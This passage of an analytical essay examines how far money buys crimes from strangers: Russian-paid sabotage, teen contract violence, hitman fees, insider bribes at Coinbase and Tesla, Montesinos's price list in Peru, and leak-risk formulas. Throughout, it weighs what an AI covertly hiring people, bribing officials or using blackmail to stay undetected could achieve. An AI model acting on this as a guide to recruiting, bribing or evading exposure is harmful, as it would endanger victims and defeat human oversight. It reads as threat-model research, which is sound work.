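Suppose a project has eight jobs, each with a 90% chance of success. If the jobs are independent and nobody corrects any mistakes, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The principal could give each job to two people, so that a job fails only if both fail. This raises the project's chance of success to 0.99^8, or about 92%, but it doubles the wages and the number of people who might become suspicious.

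Hiring extra people also helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Motoyama and colleagues hired ten freelancers, each to get about a thousand social-network users to link to the pages of made-up cosmetics websites. Only one appeared to use real people. The others relied mostly on fake accounts, and some pairs had as many as half of their accounts in common, perhaps because they passed the job to the same subcontractors. Most of the ten had customer ratings close to 10 out of 10, so a buyer could not have spotted the problem from the ratings.

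The North Korean plot also ran into problems. Kim changed his travel plans at least once while the agents were waiting for him, and Siti arrived an hour late on the day of the killing. Her handler was at the airport and could adjust the plan. An AI could also track the whole plan and change it quickly, but it would depend on reports from workers who might not realise that a delay mattered.

### Workers who talk

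Workers can sometimes piece a project together by comparing notes or searching online for the wording of an odd advertisement, but comparing notes can also reassure them. Christin and colleagues found workers on internet forums discussing the program they were paid to run. The workers had judged the job legitimate because the researchers paid on time and antivirus software had not flagged the program, although neither fact showed that it was safe. One worker wrongly believed that the program was scanning for ways into computers and was happy to run it anyway.

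People who don't know a project is secret have no reason to keep it secret. Siti told her parents about her new job. The night before the killing, a friend said on video that Siti was going to be a celebrity. After the killing, Siti went back to the hotel where she worked, and police arrested her there two nights later.

Gooi argued that the women could never have exposed the plot because they knew nothing about it. But Siti could still tell police when she had worked, what she had done and how much the men had paid her. Workers who don't know the plan can still be useful witnesses, and splitting a project into more jobs usually creates more of them, even though each one knows less.

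## Does money buy serious crime from strangers?

Siti Aisyah said she thought she was performing in a prank show, but many other people have knowingly committed crimes for pay from someone they had never met. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, investigators have blamed Russian intelligence services for hiring people across Europe to film targets, vandalise buildings and set fires. Recruiters often find these people through messaging apps. Criminal gangs hire teenagers to shoot people in a similar way.

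These cases are better evidence than laboratory experiments of what a distant payer can get people to do, because the crimes are serious and the people who commit them can go to prison. But most cases that become public are ones where somebody got caught.

### Sabotage arranged by message

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC count incidents in Europe that they link to Russia. Their 2025 report listed 110 acts of sabotage, including attempts, between January 2022 and July 2025, according to DW. *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, an online summary, lists 89 of them as carried out and 21 as foiled by the authorities.

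ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) raised the total to 151. Only 12 of the 41 incidents it added happened in the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The other 29 were older cases that had taken months or years to come to light.

The success rate was 89 out of 110, but some of the acts are easy. The newer cases include sticking up posters and pouring paint over Jewish sites, as well as blowing up a railway line in Poland. The count may also leave out plots that failed unnoticed. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but its police rarely identified who was behind them, so nobody knows how many belong in the count.

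The dataset includes 172 perpetrators. About 95% had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and ICCT concludes that all but one acted at least partly for money. Around half travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those who did received only a few hundred euros. Payers often started with a small sum for a simple task, then offered more for a more serious one.

Online channels linked to Russia, which posed as British right-wing extremists, also advertised fixed prices of £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle.

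The largest group of recruits came from former Soviet states, most often Ukraine, and many of them were unemployed or in debt. Eleven perpetrators were under 18, and 44 had criminal records. The sabotage cases suggest that hardship matters more than it seemed to among the students in the mouse experiment, but the dataset can't prove this because it doesn't cover people who refused.

Payers used lies as well as money. Recruiters often hid who the client was, especially from young people. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. They wanted someone whose hatred would make the job more attractive.

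The work was sometimes poor. In September 2024, a network run by Russian military intelligence made two attempts to burn equipment at a Lithuanian manufacturer that supplied Ukraine. The pair who made the second attempt travelled from Spain and failed to set the equipment alight. The network also sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage.

### The warehouse in Leyton

The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) give an unusually full account of a paid attack, including how the job passed from one person to the next. On 20 March 2024, two men set fire to warehouses in Leyton, east London. The warehouses' occupants sent goods to Ukraine, including satellite equipment. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage, but nobody was hurt, although there were flats five metres from the wall.

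The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation by then directly controlled by the Russian leadership, ordered the attack. It used anonymous online accounts to deal with Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester who had contacted the group himself. Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact who worked at Gatwick Airport. Reeves recruited Nii Kojo Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother, and the jury later acquitted the driver of knowing involvement.

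Wagner therefore had to find only one willing stranger. After Earl and Reeves, most recruits came through friends and neighbours, who had more reason to trust each other than to trust an anonymous account. This seems to be common. ICCT found that about 90% of perpetrators acted with at least one other person and that friends played a crucial part in recruiting the young.

The men expected far more money than they seem to have received. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, and Reeves said he was supposed to get £8,000. But Earl's contacts criticised the men for carrying out the attack clumsily and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. The court saw no evidence that Mensah got his £20,000, and Reeves said Earl told him he would not be paid.

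If Earl's €5,000 was the whole payment, the fire caused damage worth around 300 times what it cost Wagner. The deal was much worse for Mensah, who presumably didn't expect to be caught. He was sentenced to ten years, nine of them in custody, so even the full £20,000 would have come to about £2,200 for each of those nine years.

The court also found that Mensah, Rose, Asmena and Reeves did not know about the Russian connection until after the fire. They had therefore agreed a price without knowing how serious their crime was. The judge still treated the crime's link to terrorism as a reason for somewhat longer sentences. She compared the men to a burglar who steals a locked case without knowing that it contains medicine for a gravely ill person.

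ICCT lists Earl's group among its 26 "believers", people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance who usually knew they were working for Russia. The judge, who had heard more evidence about Earl, thought his support for Russia might have been role play and found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". The other arsonists didn't know about Russia's part, so the group looks much more like people who complied for money than ICCT's label suggests.

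### How the plot came apart

The arsonists were careless. Security cameras filmed them, and Rose dropped a large knife at the scene. According to Counter Terrorism Policing, specialist detectives took over from local police after officers learned of an arson attack on a Madrid warehouse belonging to the same Ukrainian company. Ordering the Madrid attack had therefore helped to expose the purpose of the London fire. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the London fire, and Reeves and Mensah the following week.

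By then Earl was planning to attack a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident. He had discussed the shop with Ashton Evans, a 19-year-old drug contact in Wales, who agreed to arrange an attack for £25,000. Earl warned Evans that he would get at most a quarter of the money unless the building burned down completely. A payer can easily check this from abroad, since a large fire in central London would be on the news.

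Evans did not tell the police what he knew, even after Earl's arrest, and the court sentenced him to seven years for this, six of them in custody. Reeves had also boasted about the work to a close friend. So at least two people outside the group that burned the warehouse knew something about the plans, but the judge did not mention a tip-off from either.

The recruits' experience with the first job did not put them off the second. Reeves kept discussing the Mayfair attacks after Earl refused to pay him, and he approached Mensah again. He said he was stringing Earl along, and the judge accepted that he may have hoped to get the money he felt he was owed. The unpaid debt may have kept him in contact with Earl, though it would normally make a worker leave.

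### Teenagers who shoot for money

European police call the other large market "violence as a service". In April 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a taskforce with 11 countries to investigate it. The taskforce made 280 arrests in its first year and identified more than 1,400 people linked to these crimes, according to *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (Blackburn, 2026).

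Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues (2026) report in *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* that Europol's investigators have counted at least ten contract killings by minors in Western Europe since the taskforce began. They also counted more than 100 other crimes involving children, including bombings, kidnappings and stabbings. Drug gangs ordered most of them.

The offers vary widely. In June 2025, OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* reported offers of up to €20,000 to recruits as young as 13. A year later, a Europol spokesperson told Katersky and colleagues that offers in Sweden ran from €3,000 to €40,000, without specifying the crimes. The gangs often don't pay, particularly if the police catch the recruit.

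Norway's national criminal investigation service, Kripos, describes the same pattern in *Vold som handelsvare* ("Violence as a commodity", 2025). A customer pays for the violence, a recruiter finds someone to commit it, and others supply weapons, transport or somewhere to stay. The young person who commits it may not know the victim or the area. According to Kripos, the police had recorded at least ten completed jobs in Norway by October 2025 and had prevented at least ten more.

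Kripos adds that customers and recruiters know the police will usually catch the recruits, but hide this from them. They promise the recruits a way to escape, which often doesn't exist. Promising quick payment makes the money look certain, and making the job sound safe lowers the minimum pay a recruit will accept. A gang that doesn't intend to pay can also offer a large sum.

In March 2025, a 16-year-old who had taken one of these jobs to pay off a debt shot and killed Rio, also 16, in Stockholm. Rio was not the intended target. Police arrested the gunman less than an hour later as he waited for a taxi, still carrying the gun, and a court sentenced him to nine and a half years in prison. Katersky and colleagues quote Andy Kraag, the taskforce's lead investigator, as saying that most such recruits get caught because they have no idea what they are doing.

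Gangs can keep using workers who do the job badly because the workers go to prison in their place. Children under 15 are even more useful to gangs because Swedish law does not allow their prosecution. In the Europol taskforce's first six months, police arrested 63 people accused of carrying out or planning the violence, 84 recruiters and 40 other helpers, but only six of the people who ordered it, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*.

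Gangs also rely on much more than payment. Recruiters befriend children, offer them status and make violence look like a video game. Kripos' *Trusler mot unge utøvere involvert i voldsoppdrag for kriminelle nettverk* (2025), a police report on threats against young recruits, describes small gifts such as pizza, shoes or a bus ticket, which the gang later treats as a debt. The gang also uses what it knows about the child to make threats. A child who shoots somebody in this situation may be acting as much from fear as for money.

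An AI could message many recruits at once and guide them remotely, as the gangs do. Kripos found that the recruits needed little skill beyond using encrypted messages and following instructions. But an AI starting alone would lack a gang's reputation, its friends of friends and its people on the ground. It would have to build a criminal network or use an existing one before it could copy this method.

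### What does a contract killing cost?

Adults kill for money too. *Exposing the British Hitman*, by MacIntyre, Wilson and colleagues, describes research that used newspaper reports to find and classify British contract killers, covering 27 cases between 1974 and 2013. The average fee was £15,180, according to the University of Brighton's *The British Hitman 1970–2014*. The highest was £100,000, and the lowest was £200, paid to the youngest killer, who was 15.

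Unless the researchers adjusted for inflation, the £15,180 average combines pounds worth very different amounts. It also doesn't show what a new customer would get for that sum. According to The Japan Times' *Masters and dilettantes* (2014), a significant proportion of the killers lost their nerve or bungled the job. The researchers divided them into novices, dilettantes, journeymen and masters.

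Australian prices look similar. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Contract killings in Australia* describes a 2003 study by Mouzos and Venditto of 69 completed and 94 attempted contract killings between July 1989 and June 2002. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Murder for Hire in Australia* gives an average payment of $15,000, with three-quarters of payments below $20,000. Zee News reported an average of $12,700 and a range from $380 to $76,000, probably converted into US dollars.

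The customers' motives help explain why some contracts succeed. Across all 163 Australian cases, the most common motive was the end of an intimate relationship. But among completed killings with a known motive, the most common was criminal business, with 15 cases, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Contract killings*. A drug trafficker probably knows people who have already used violence, while a jealous husband has to ask around and may ask somebody who goes to the police.

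An AI that approached strangers would start out more like the jealous husband. It could offer as much as a trafficker but wouldn't know whom to offer it to. On the fraudulent murder-for-hire websites, customers in that position can easily lose their money without anyone being killed.

### Police officers who pose as killers

In many attempted contract killings, the person hired is an undercover police officer. The customer asks an acquaintance for help, the acquaintance tells the police, and an officer meets the customer posing as a killer. We learn from such a case that the customer was willing to pay for a murder, but not how many people would commit one. We also can't use any price they agree on to infer the lowest price a real killer would accept, because the officer would have accepted almost any sum.

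The 94 Australian attempts don't mean that 58% of contracts fail, because that figure depends partly on how many customers police found before anyone died. It also leaves out conversations that nobody reported and murders that police never recognised as paid killings.

Studying only people who were caught also distorts estimates of price and quality. Suppose competent killers carry out 20 contracts at £50,000 each and amateurs carry out 80 at £5,000 each. If police solve 10% of the competent killers' contracts and 60% of the amateurs', researchers see two contracts by competent killers and 48 by amateurs. In their data, the average price is £6,800 and competent killers carry out 4% of contracts. The true figures are £14,000 and 20%.

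The numbers in this example are invented, but the British researchers had the same problem. The killers they classed as "masters" were the hardest to study because they were the least likely to be caught, according to Kotaku Australia's account of the research. The known cases therefore probably make contract killers look cheaper and less competent than they are, but they still show that some people will kill for a few hundred pounds.

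### Buying somebody's access

A principal may not need violence if someone inside an organisation already has what it wants. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed a few support workers outside the United States to copy customers' records. The records covered less than 1% of Coinbase's monthly customers and included names, addresses and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to use the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency.

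The attackers then demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the breach quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million, mostly for repairing the damage and repaying customers. Its announcement did not give the size of the bribes, but the amount needed to bribe a support worker could be tiny compared with those losses.

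A much larger offer failed at Tesla in 2020. According to American prosecutors, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, travelled to Nevada and offered an employee at Tesla's factory there $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which informed the FBI, and the FBI arrested Kriuchkov that August. He pleaded guilty the following year.

The two cases differ in how easily the criminals could replace the person they approached. Many support workers could open the same customer records, so the criminals could keep asking until a few agreed. Kriuchkov's group had picked one employee, and the plan failed when he reported the offer. The group had also sent Kriuchkov to make the offer in person, which exposed him to arrest. An AI could make its offer in writing, but the employee might have even less reason to believe it would pay a million dollars.

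Money seems to have motivated American spies less in some periods than in others. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Katherine Herbig found that money was the most common motive among Americans caught spying during the Cold War. After 1990, divided loyalties became more important, and most of the known spies received no payment.

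Many of the spies Herbig studied had also volunteered. They chose a foreign government they expected to want their secrets and to be able to protect or reward them. An anonymous AI would attract few such volunteers unless it had become known as a buyer. Herbig's figures leave out spies who were never caught, who may have been paid better or been more careful with the money.

### Who accepts, and who reports the offer?

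The known cases vary a great deal by type of act:

| Act | Who accepted | Price | Quality of the work | Reports of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage for Russia | Often people short of money, about a quarter with criminal records | A few hundred to several thousand euros | Mixed, with some failed attacks | Rate unknown; Evans kept quiet |
| Violence ordered online | Teenagers, some in debt | €3,000 to €40,000 offered, often unpaid | Sometimes deadly, but most recruits get caught | Rate unknown |
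| Contract killing | People aged 15 to 63 in the British cases | £200 to £100,000 in Britain | Many lost their nerve or bungled it | Common enough for police to pose as killers |
| Copying company records | A few Coinbase support workers | Not disclosed | Good enough to cause large losses | Rate unknown |
| Putting malicious software on a network | Nobody in the Tesla case | $1 million offered | Never attempted | The employee reported it |
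| Espionage | Insiders, many of them volunteers | Often nothing after 1990 | Hard to judge from those caught | Rate unknown |

More harmful crimes don't always cost more. A 15-year-old killed someone for £200, while a Tesla employee refused $1 million to help with a crime that need not have injured anyone. The price seems to depend more on what the person stands to lose, how much of the risk they understand and whether somebody else could do the job. A factory worker with a career has more to lose than a homeless person and is probably harder to fool.

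A high offer also doesn't prove that the person would have refused less. Kriuchkov's group may have offered $1 million because it expected to extort far more from Tesla. Another employee with the same access might have accepted a tenth of that, and nobody would have learned the price unless the plan later failed.

Recruits who work for little money can botch the job or expose other plots. The Stockholm gunman shot the wrong person, and Wagner's recruits led detectives to a second plot. A payer who wants disruption may not mind, because a badly set fire still frightens people and the next recruit costs little. A single arrest could matter far more to an AI that had to stay undetected during a long project.

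### What hidden successes would change

Successful crimes are the least likely to appear in these studies. A paid arson attack can pass for an accident, and an insider who sells a file once may never come under suspicion. The true number of paid crimes is therefore higher than the known number, and the people who commit them are probably more competent on average than those who end up in court.

The known cases still show that some people commit arson and even murder for a payer they have never met, often for small sums and without knowing the payer's motive. Any hidden successes would only strengthen that conclusion.

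The share of people who accept is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on refusals that nobody sees. One of the pro-Wagner channels that carried recruitment advertisements had more than 500,000 subscribers. Almost all of them presumably ignored the advertisements, and the police have no record of those who did. The acceptance rate could therefore be very low even if there were many hidden successes. Without a count of refusals, it is also impossible to calculate how often people report an offer.

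How many paid crimes could succeed undetected also depends on the type of crime. Investigators can usually count deaths and large fires, even if they never find the payer. The number of unsolved killings, disappearances and deaths mistaken for accidents therefore sets a rough upper limit on undetected contract murders. Data theft has no such limit, because copying leaves the original in place. Coinbase, for example, had noticed some support workers opening records without a business reason and dismissed them, but it recognised the incidents as one campaign only after the criminals wrote to demand money.

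## What did bribes buy in Peru in the 1990s, and at what price?

People who pay bribes usually avoid leaving records, so most known cases are ones that went wrong. Peru in the 1990s is an exception. Vladimiro Montesinos, who in practice ran the country's intelligence service, bribed judges, politicians and media owners, had many of them sign receipts or contracts, and filmed many of the meetings. When the government fell in 2000, investigators obtained much of this material, including records of bribes that had worked.

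*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) used the records to compare what Montesinos paid different people. A television owner typically got about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician.

### Buying a democracy instead of closing it

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 as a political novice without an established party. His adviser, Montesinos, had been expelled from the army over charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and had later worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, but elections resumed in 1995. By the late 1990s Peru again had an elected Congress, courts and a private press, all of which could obstruct him.

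According to American RadioWorks' *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, Montesinos bought these institutions rather than openly seizing them because he wanted to avoid the sanctions that dictatorships often face. The payments that McMillan and Zoido studied date from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori elected to a third term.

By 2000 the intelligence service had a secret budget of about $1.5 million a month, and Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million of it without explaining why. The armed forces and the interior ministry gave him another $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash. He also took money from state contracts and illegal businesses. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, put the total at $8 million to $9 million a month.

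It is less clear who the principal was, because Montesinos and Fujimori each had an obvious reason to blame the other. After his arrest in 2001, Montesinos swore that Fujimori had ordered and supervised his payments to legislators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru's Ex-Spy Chief Ties Bribes to Fujimori*. Fujimori claimed not to have known what Montesinos was doing, which McMillan and Zoido find implausible.

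### The price list

The table gives McMillan and Zoido's figures in US dollars, the currency Montesinos normally used for bribes.

| Who took the money | Monthly payment to each | Monthly total for the group | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Mostly $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000, partly a guess | Favourable rulings in court and on the elections board |
| Opposition legislators | $7,000 to $50,000, most often $10,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 | A majority in Congress, and informants in other parties |
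| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million for each of the three largest private channels | More than $3 million | Control of the news and of all political coverage |

The total for judges is the least reliable figure. The receipts suggest about $100,000 a month, and McMillan and Zoido added estimates for 26 other judges who reportedly took bribes of unknown size. They also assumed that judges received their bribes monthly, which a video confirms for only one judge.

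The television figures don't quite fit together either. Channel 4, the largest station, got $1.5 million a month and Channel 2 got $500,000. According to the study's text, Channel 5 got "a similar sum" to Channel 2, which would make $2.5 million a month for the three. But the study's table lists a $9 million contract for Channel 5, the same amount Channel 4 received for six months. If Channel 5's contract also covered six months, the three channels together got $3.5 million a month, which fits the stated total better. Television was by far the most expensive group on either reading.

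Bribes to judges and legislators were large compared with their pay. Senior judges typically got two or three times their official salary in bribes. Legislators earned about $4,500 a month in 1995, plus the same amount for expenses. The highest-bribed legislator, Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar, got $50,000 a month after negotiating for three weeks with advice from her husband, a mayor. McMillan and Zoido think she got more because she bargained hard and because Montesinos was getting two politicians for one price.

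Montesinos also paid in favours. One judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an education in the United States for his daughter. Montesinos added a first-class plane ticket for her. The owner of Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for help with his own business and his legal problems.

Montesinos paid the tabloid *El Tío* by the piece. He paid $500 for a short article, $5,000 for a full-page article, and $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline. He could check the work by buying a copy of the paper.

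### Why did television cost so much more?

McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth fully explains the size of the bribes, and put more weight on how easily Montesinos could replace each person he bribed. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed them. But the owners' channels were heavily in debt, which is said to be why they took bribes at all.

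Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bribed 12 opposition legislators to change parties and five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. If a legislator asked for too much, he could try another, since there were 52 more in the opposition he hadn't bribed.

Judges were replaceable too. A Supreme Court ruling needed only three votes out of five, and in the lower courts Montesinos had some power to send a sensitive case to a friendly judge. By 1997, 73% of judges had only provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them.

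Television was different because a single popular channel could expose the scheme to millions of people, even if Montesinos had bribed the owners of all the others. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what the whole scheme was worth to Montesinos.

### Three votes out of five, or all five

Suppose a developer wants to bribe a five-member planning committee to approve a building. Approval is worth $100,000 to the developer, and each member would accept a bribe of $5,000 or more.

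If three votes are enough, nobody can charge much more than $5,000, because a member who demands $20,000 will lose the deal to a colleague who would accept $6,000. The developer pays about $15,000 in total. It might spend another $5,000 on a fourth member, so that none of the others can demand more just before the vote. Montesinos's two spare legislators would have given him the same protection.

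Now suppose the decision has to be unanimous. The five reservation prices add up to $25,000, which leaves $75,000 to bargain over. Any member or the developer can block the deal by refusing it. If all six have equal bargaining power and split the $75,000 equally, each gets $12,500. Each member then receives $5,000 + $12,500 = $17,500, and the bribes total $87,500.

The members' greed and honesty haven't changed, but each now gets three and a half times as much. A high bribe may therefore reflect how badly the briber needs that person rather than how reluctant the person is to take it.

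A decision that must be unanimous is also easier for one honest person to block. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of refusing a bribe of any size, the developer can find three willing members more than 99% of the time, but all five will be willing only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

### Limits of the hold-out explanation

McMillan and Zoido's second reason for television's high price is that Montesinos had more to lose there. People who dislike a government may not protest unless they expect many others to join them. When television reports a government's wrongdoing, each viewer learns about it and also knows that millions of others have just heard the same thing. Montesinos could survive criticism in a serious newspaper. On one tape he dismissed the daily *La República* because it printed only 20,000 copies.

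Montesinos's deals with smaller channels suggest that audience size mattered at least as much as the power to hold out. Channel 9 could also have broadcast a damaging story, but its listed bribe was only $50,000, for dismissing two journalists. If any channel could have brought down the government, Channel 9's owner should have been able to ask for far more. Perhaps, though, neither the owner nor Montesinos realised how much damage a small channel could do.

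Montesinos could also replace a channel's owner. In 1997 Channel 2, then controlled by Baruch Ivcher, began investigating the intelligence service. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe to let the government veto news items. The interior ministry revoked the Peruvian citizenship of Ivcher, who was born in Israel, and the law barred foreigners from owning a television channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

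This led to demonstrations in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives. Repeating it with every channel would have been hard even for Montesinos. But the threat probably kept prices down, since an owner who asked for too much risked losing the station.

### How the deals held without a court

Peruvian law invalidates contracts against the public interest, so Montesinos presumably couldn't have sued anyone who took his money and did nothing. He mostly paid in monthly instalments, which gave people a reason to stay loyal, since they would lose future payments if they betrayed him. He also let them keep a good share of the gains. When one legislator asked for $20,000 a month instead of the $5,000 he was offered, Montesinos agreed without much argument.

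No court would enforce the written contracts, but they recorded what each side had promised and could incriminate the person who signed. Legislators who changed parties signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise on their honour. One of these promises committed the signer to take instructions directly from Montesinos. In a draft of their study, McMillan and Zoido add that Montesinos secretly checked signatures against national identity cards, and that nobody had tried to cheat him with a false one.

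Channel 2's contract also required it to give Montesinos a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, for $500,000 each month when he paid the channel that amount. He was to destroy the letter once the channel had done its work. If the channel broadcast what it liked instead, he could presumably have used the letter to get his money back, but few people would give an anonymous stranger that kind of security.

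Montesinos could also use the videos to threaten the people he bribed. But they showed him handing over the cash, so he couldn't release one without incriminating himself, and the threat was most believable if his position was already collapsing. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who couldn't safely dismiss a man with so much evidence against the government.

Montesinos could easily check television news because it was public. He told one owner that his staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock and measured how much coverage was for or against the government. Software could do this today at little cost. He also tapped the phones of allies and enemies, and watched live pictures from hidden cameras in Congress and the courts. An outsider would find this kind of surveillance much harder.

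The state's power to punish backed up the bribes. Montesinos ran death squads, and in 2024 he admitted responsibility for a 1992 massacre in which one of them killed six people, according to El País' *Vladimiro Montesinos, el oscuro asesor de Fujimori, seguirá en prisión* (2026). The squads mostly targeted peasants and students, and on one tape Montesinos rejected a suggestion to threaten Ivcher with death as "madness". But a judge or television owner who considered betraying him would have known what he was capable of.

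### The channel he didn't buy

The arrangement collapsed less than four months after Fujimori won his third term in May 2000. Pinchi, the bookkeeper, took a tape from Montesinos's office that showed Montesinos paying $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, one of the legislators who changed parties. The tape reached two opposition politicians, and one of them, Fernando Olivera, played it at a press conference on 14 September.

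Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, warning them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the tape over and over. Activists put up large screens in the streets so other people could watch.

The bribed channels then began showing the tape too. Their silence was worth much less once so many people had seen it, and ignoring the story would have made it obvious they were hiding something. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. About 1,600 Peruvians later faced criminal charges for their part in the network.

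It isn't clear whether Montesinos could have bought Channel N. Its owners also owned *El Comercio*, a profitable newspaper founded in 1839, and may have valued their reputation more than anything he could offer. He may also have thought the station too small to matter.

Exposure doesn't always bring down a government. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting, but Kuchma survived the protests that followed. Fujimori was already weak when the Kouri tape came out, because economic growth had slowed and an election widely seen as rigged had set off protests. McMillan and Zoido also think that seeing the money change hands convinced people in a way that newspaper reports had not.

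### What an anonymous payer would lack

A rich AI could afford the bribes Montesinos paid. He bought a majority in a national legislature for less than $300,000 a month. But he got that price as a known official with the government behind him. Legislators could expect him to still be there to pay them the next month, and they had little reason to fear prosecution for taking his money while he controlled so many judges. An anonymous payer would have to offer more to make up for the risks of nonpayment and prosecution.

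Montesinos could also reward people with things money alone can't buy, such as a military promotion or the presidency of the elections board, and he could punish anyone who refused or talked. An AI might use blackmail, but it couldn't revoke someone's citizenship unless it already had influence over the officials who decide that.

Montesinos later tried something similar without these advantages. In June 2021, Fujimori's daughter Keiko was about 44,000 votes behind in a presidential election and wanted officials to review thousands of votes. Montesinos, by then in a naval prison, phoned a retired officer named Pedro Rejas. In one call he appears to suggest paying three of the four members of the electoral tribunal through an intermediary, according to WOLA's *Former Peru dictator's spymaster reappears in alleged plot to swing recount* (2021). Globetrotter's *There's a Dirty Tricks Campaign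 Underway in Peru* (2021), which is critical of the Fujimori campaign, gives the price as $1 million each.

Rejas revealed recordings of the calls instead. The Buenos Aires Times' *Peru's 'Rasputin,' Vladimiro Montesinos, in spotlight for trying to influence vote* (2021) reports that the navy and the prison authority confirmed they were genuine. Rejas may have had his own reasons for exposing the plan, but Montesinos no longer had a secret police force to frighten him into silence. Olivera, who had played the Kouri tape in 2000, released these recordings too.

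## How does the number of people involved affect leaks and informants?

Every extra person who knows about a scheme could expose it, on purpose or by mistake. Montesinos's plan to bribe Peru's electoral tribunal in 2021 came out because one man released recordings of phone calls about it.

The simplest way to work out the risk is to suppose that each of *N* people has the same probability *p* of exposing the scheme in any one year, and that what one person does has no effect on the others. The scheme lasts a year only if all of them keep quiet, so its chance of surviving *t* years is

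(1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

If *p* is 1%, the chances of survival are:

| People who could expose it | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 78% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Almost zero |

A group of 500 will almost certainly fail to keep a secret for a year, even if each member has a 99% chance of keeping it. The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 50 people keeping a secret for one year run the same risk as five people keeping it for ten. A principal who needs many people can therefore partly offset the added risk by finishing sooner.

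The 1% is only a round number, though, and the results depend heavily on it.

### An estimate from three scandals

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from real secrets. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would need far too many people to keep quiet. His formula for the probability *L* that somebody has exposed a secret after *t* years is

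*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

The part in the inner brackets, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks within a year. Grimes treats it as the average number of leaks per year. For small groups, this gives almost the same answer as the simpler formula. For large groups, it overstates the chance that the secret lasts, because the average can never exceed one leak a year. With 500 people and a *p* of 1%, the chance of the secret lasting a year comes out as 37% instead of 0.7%.

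To estimate *p*, Grimes took three scandals and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. The scandals were PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected internet users' data; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest estimate of *p* per year |
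|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of these figures because it was the most favorable to the conspiracy theories. Even so, 411,000 NASA employees would have had a 95% chance of giving away a fake moon landing within 3.7 years, or within 1.8 years under the simpler formula.

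At that low value of *p*, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. But if they were as leaky as the FBI estimate suggests, the limit would be about 42. So a principal can't tell from the three cases whether to stop hiring at a few dozen people or a few thousand.

The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Its curves for groups that shrink as members die showed the probability that a secret had already come out rising and then falling. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula by adding up the risk over time as the group changes. The mistake did not affect the figures above, which are all for groups of constant size.

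### What the estimate leaves out

Grimes could only use secrets that came out. If many others stayed hidden, his method overestimates how likely people are to leak. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) points out that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still safe, so nobody can calculate what share of conspiracies fail.

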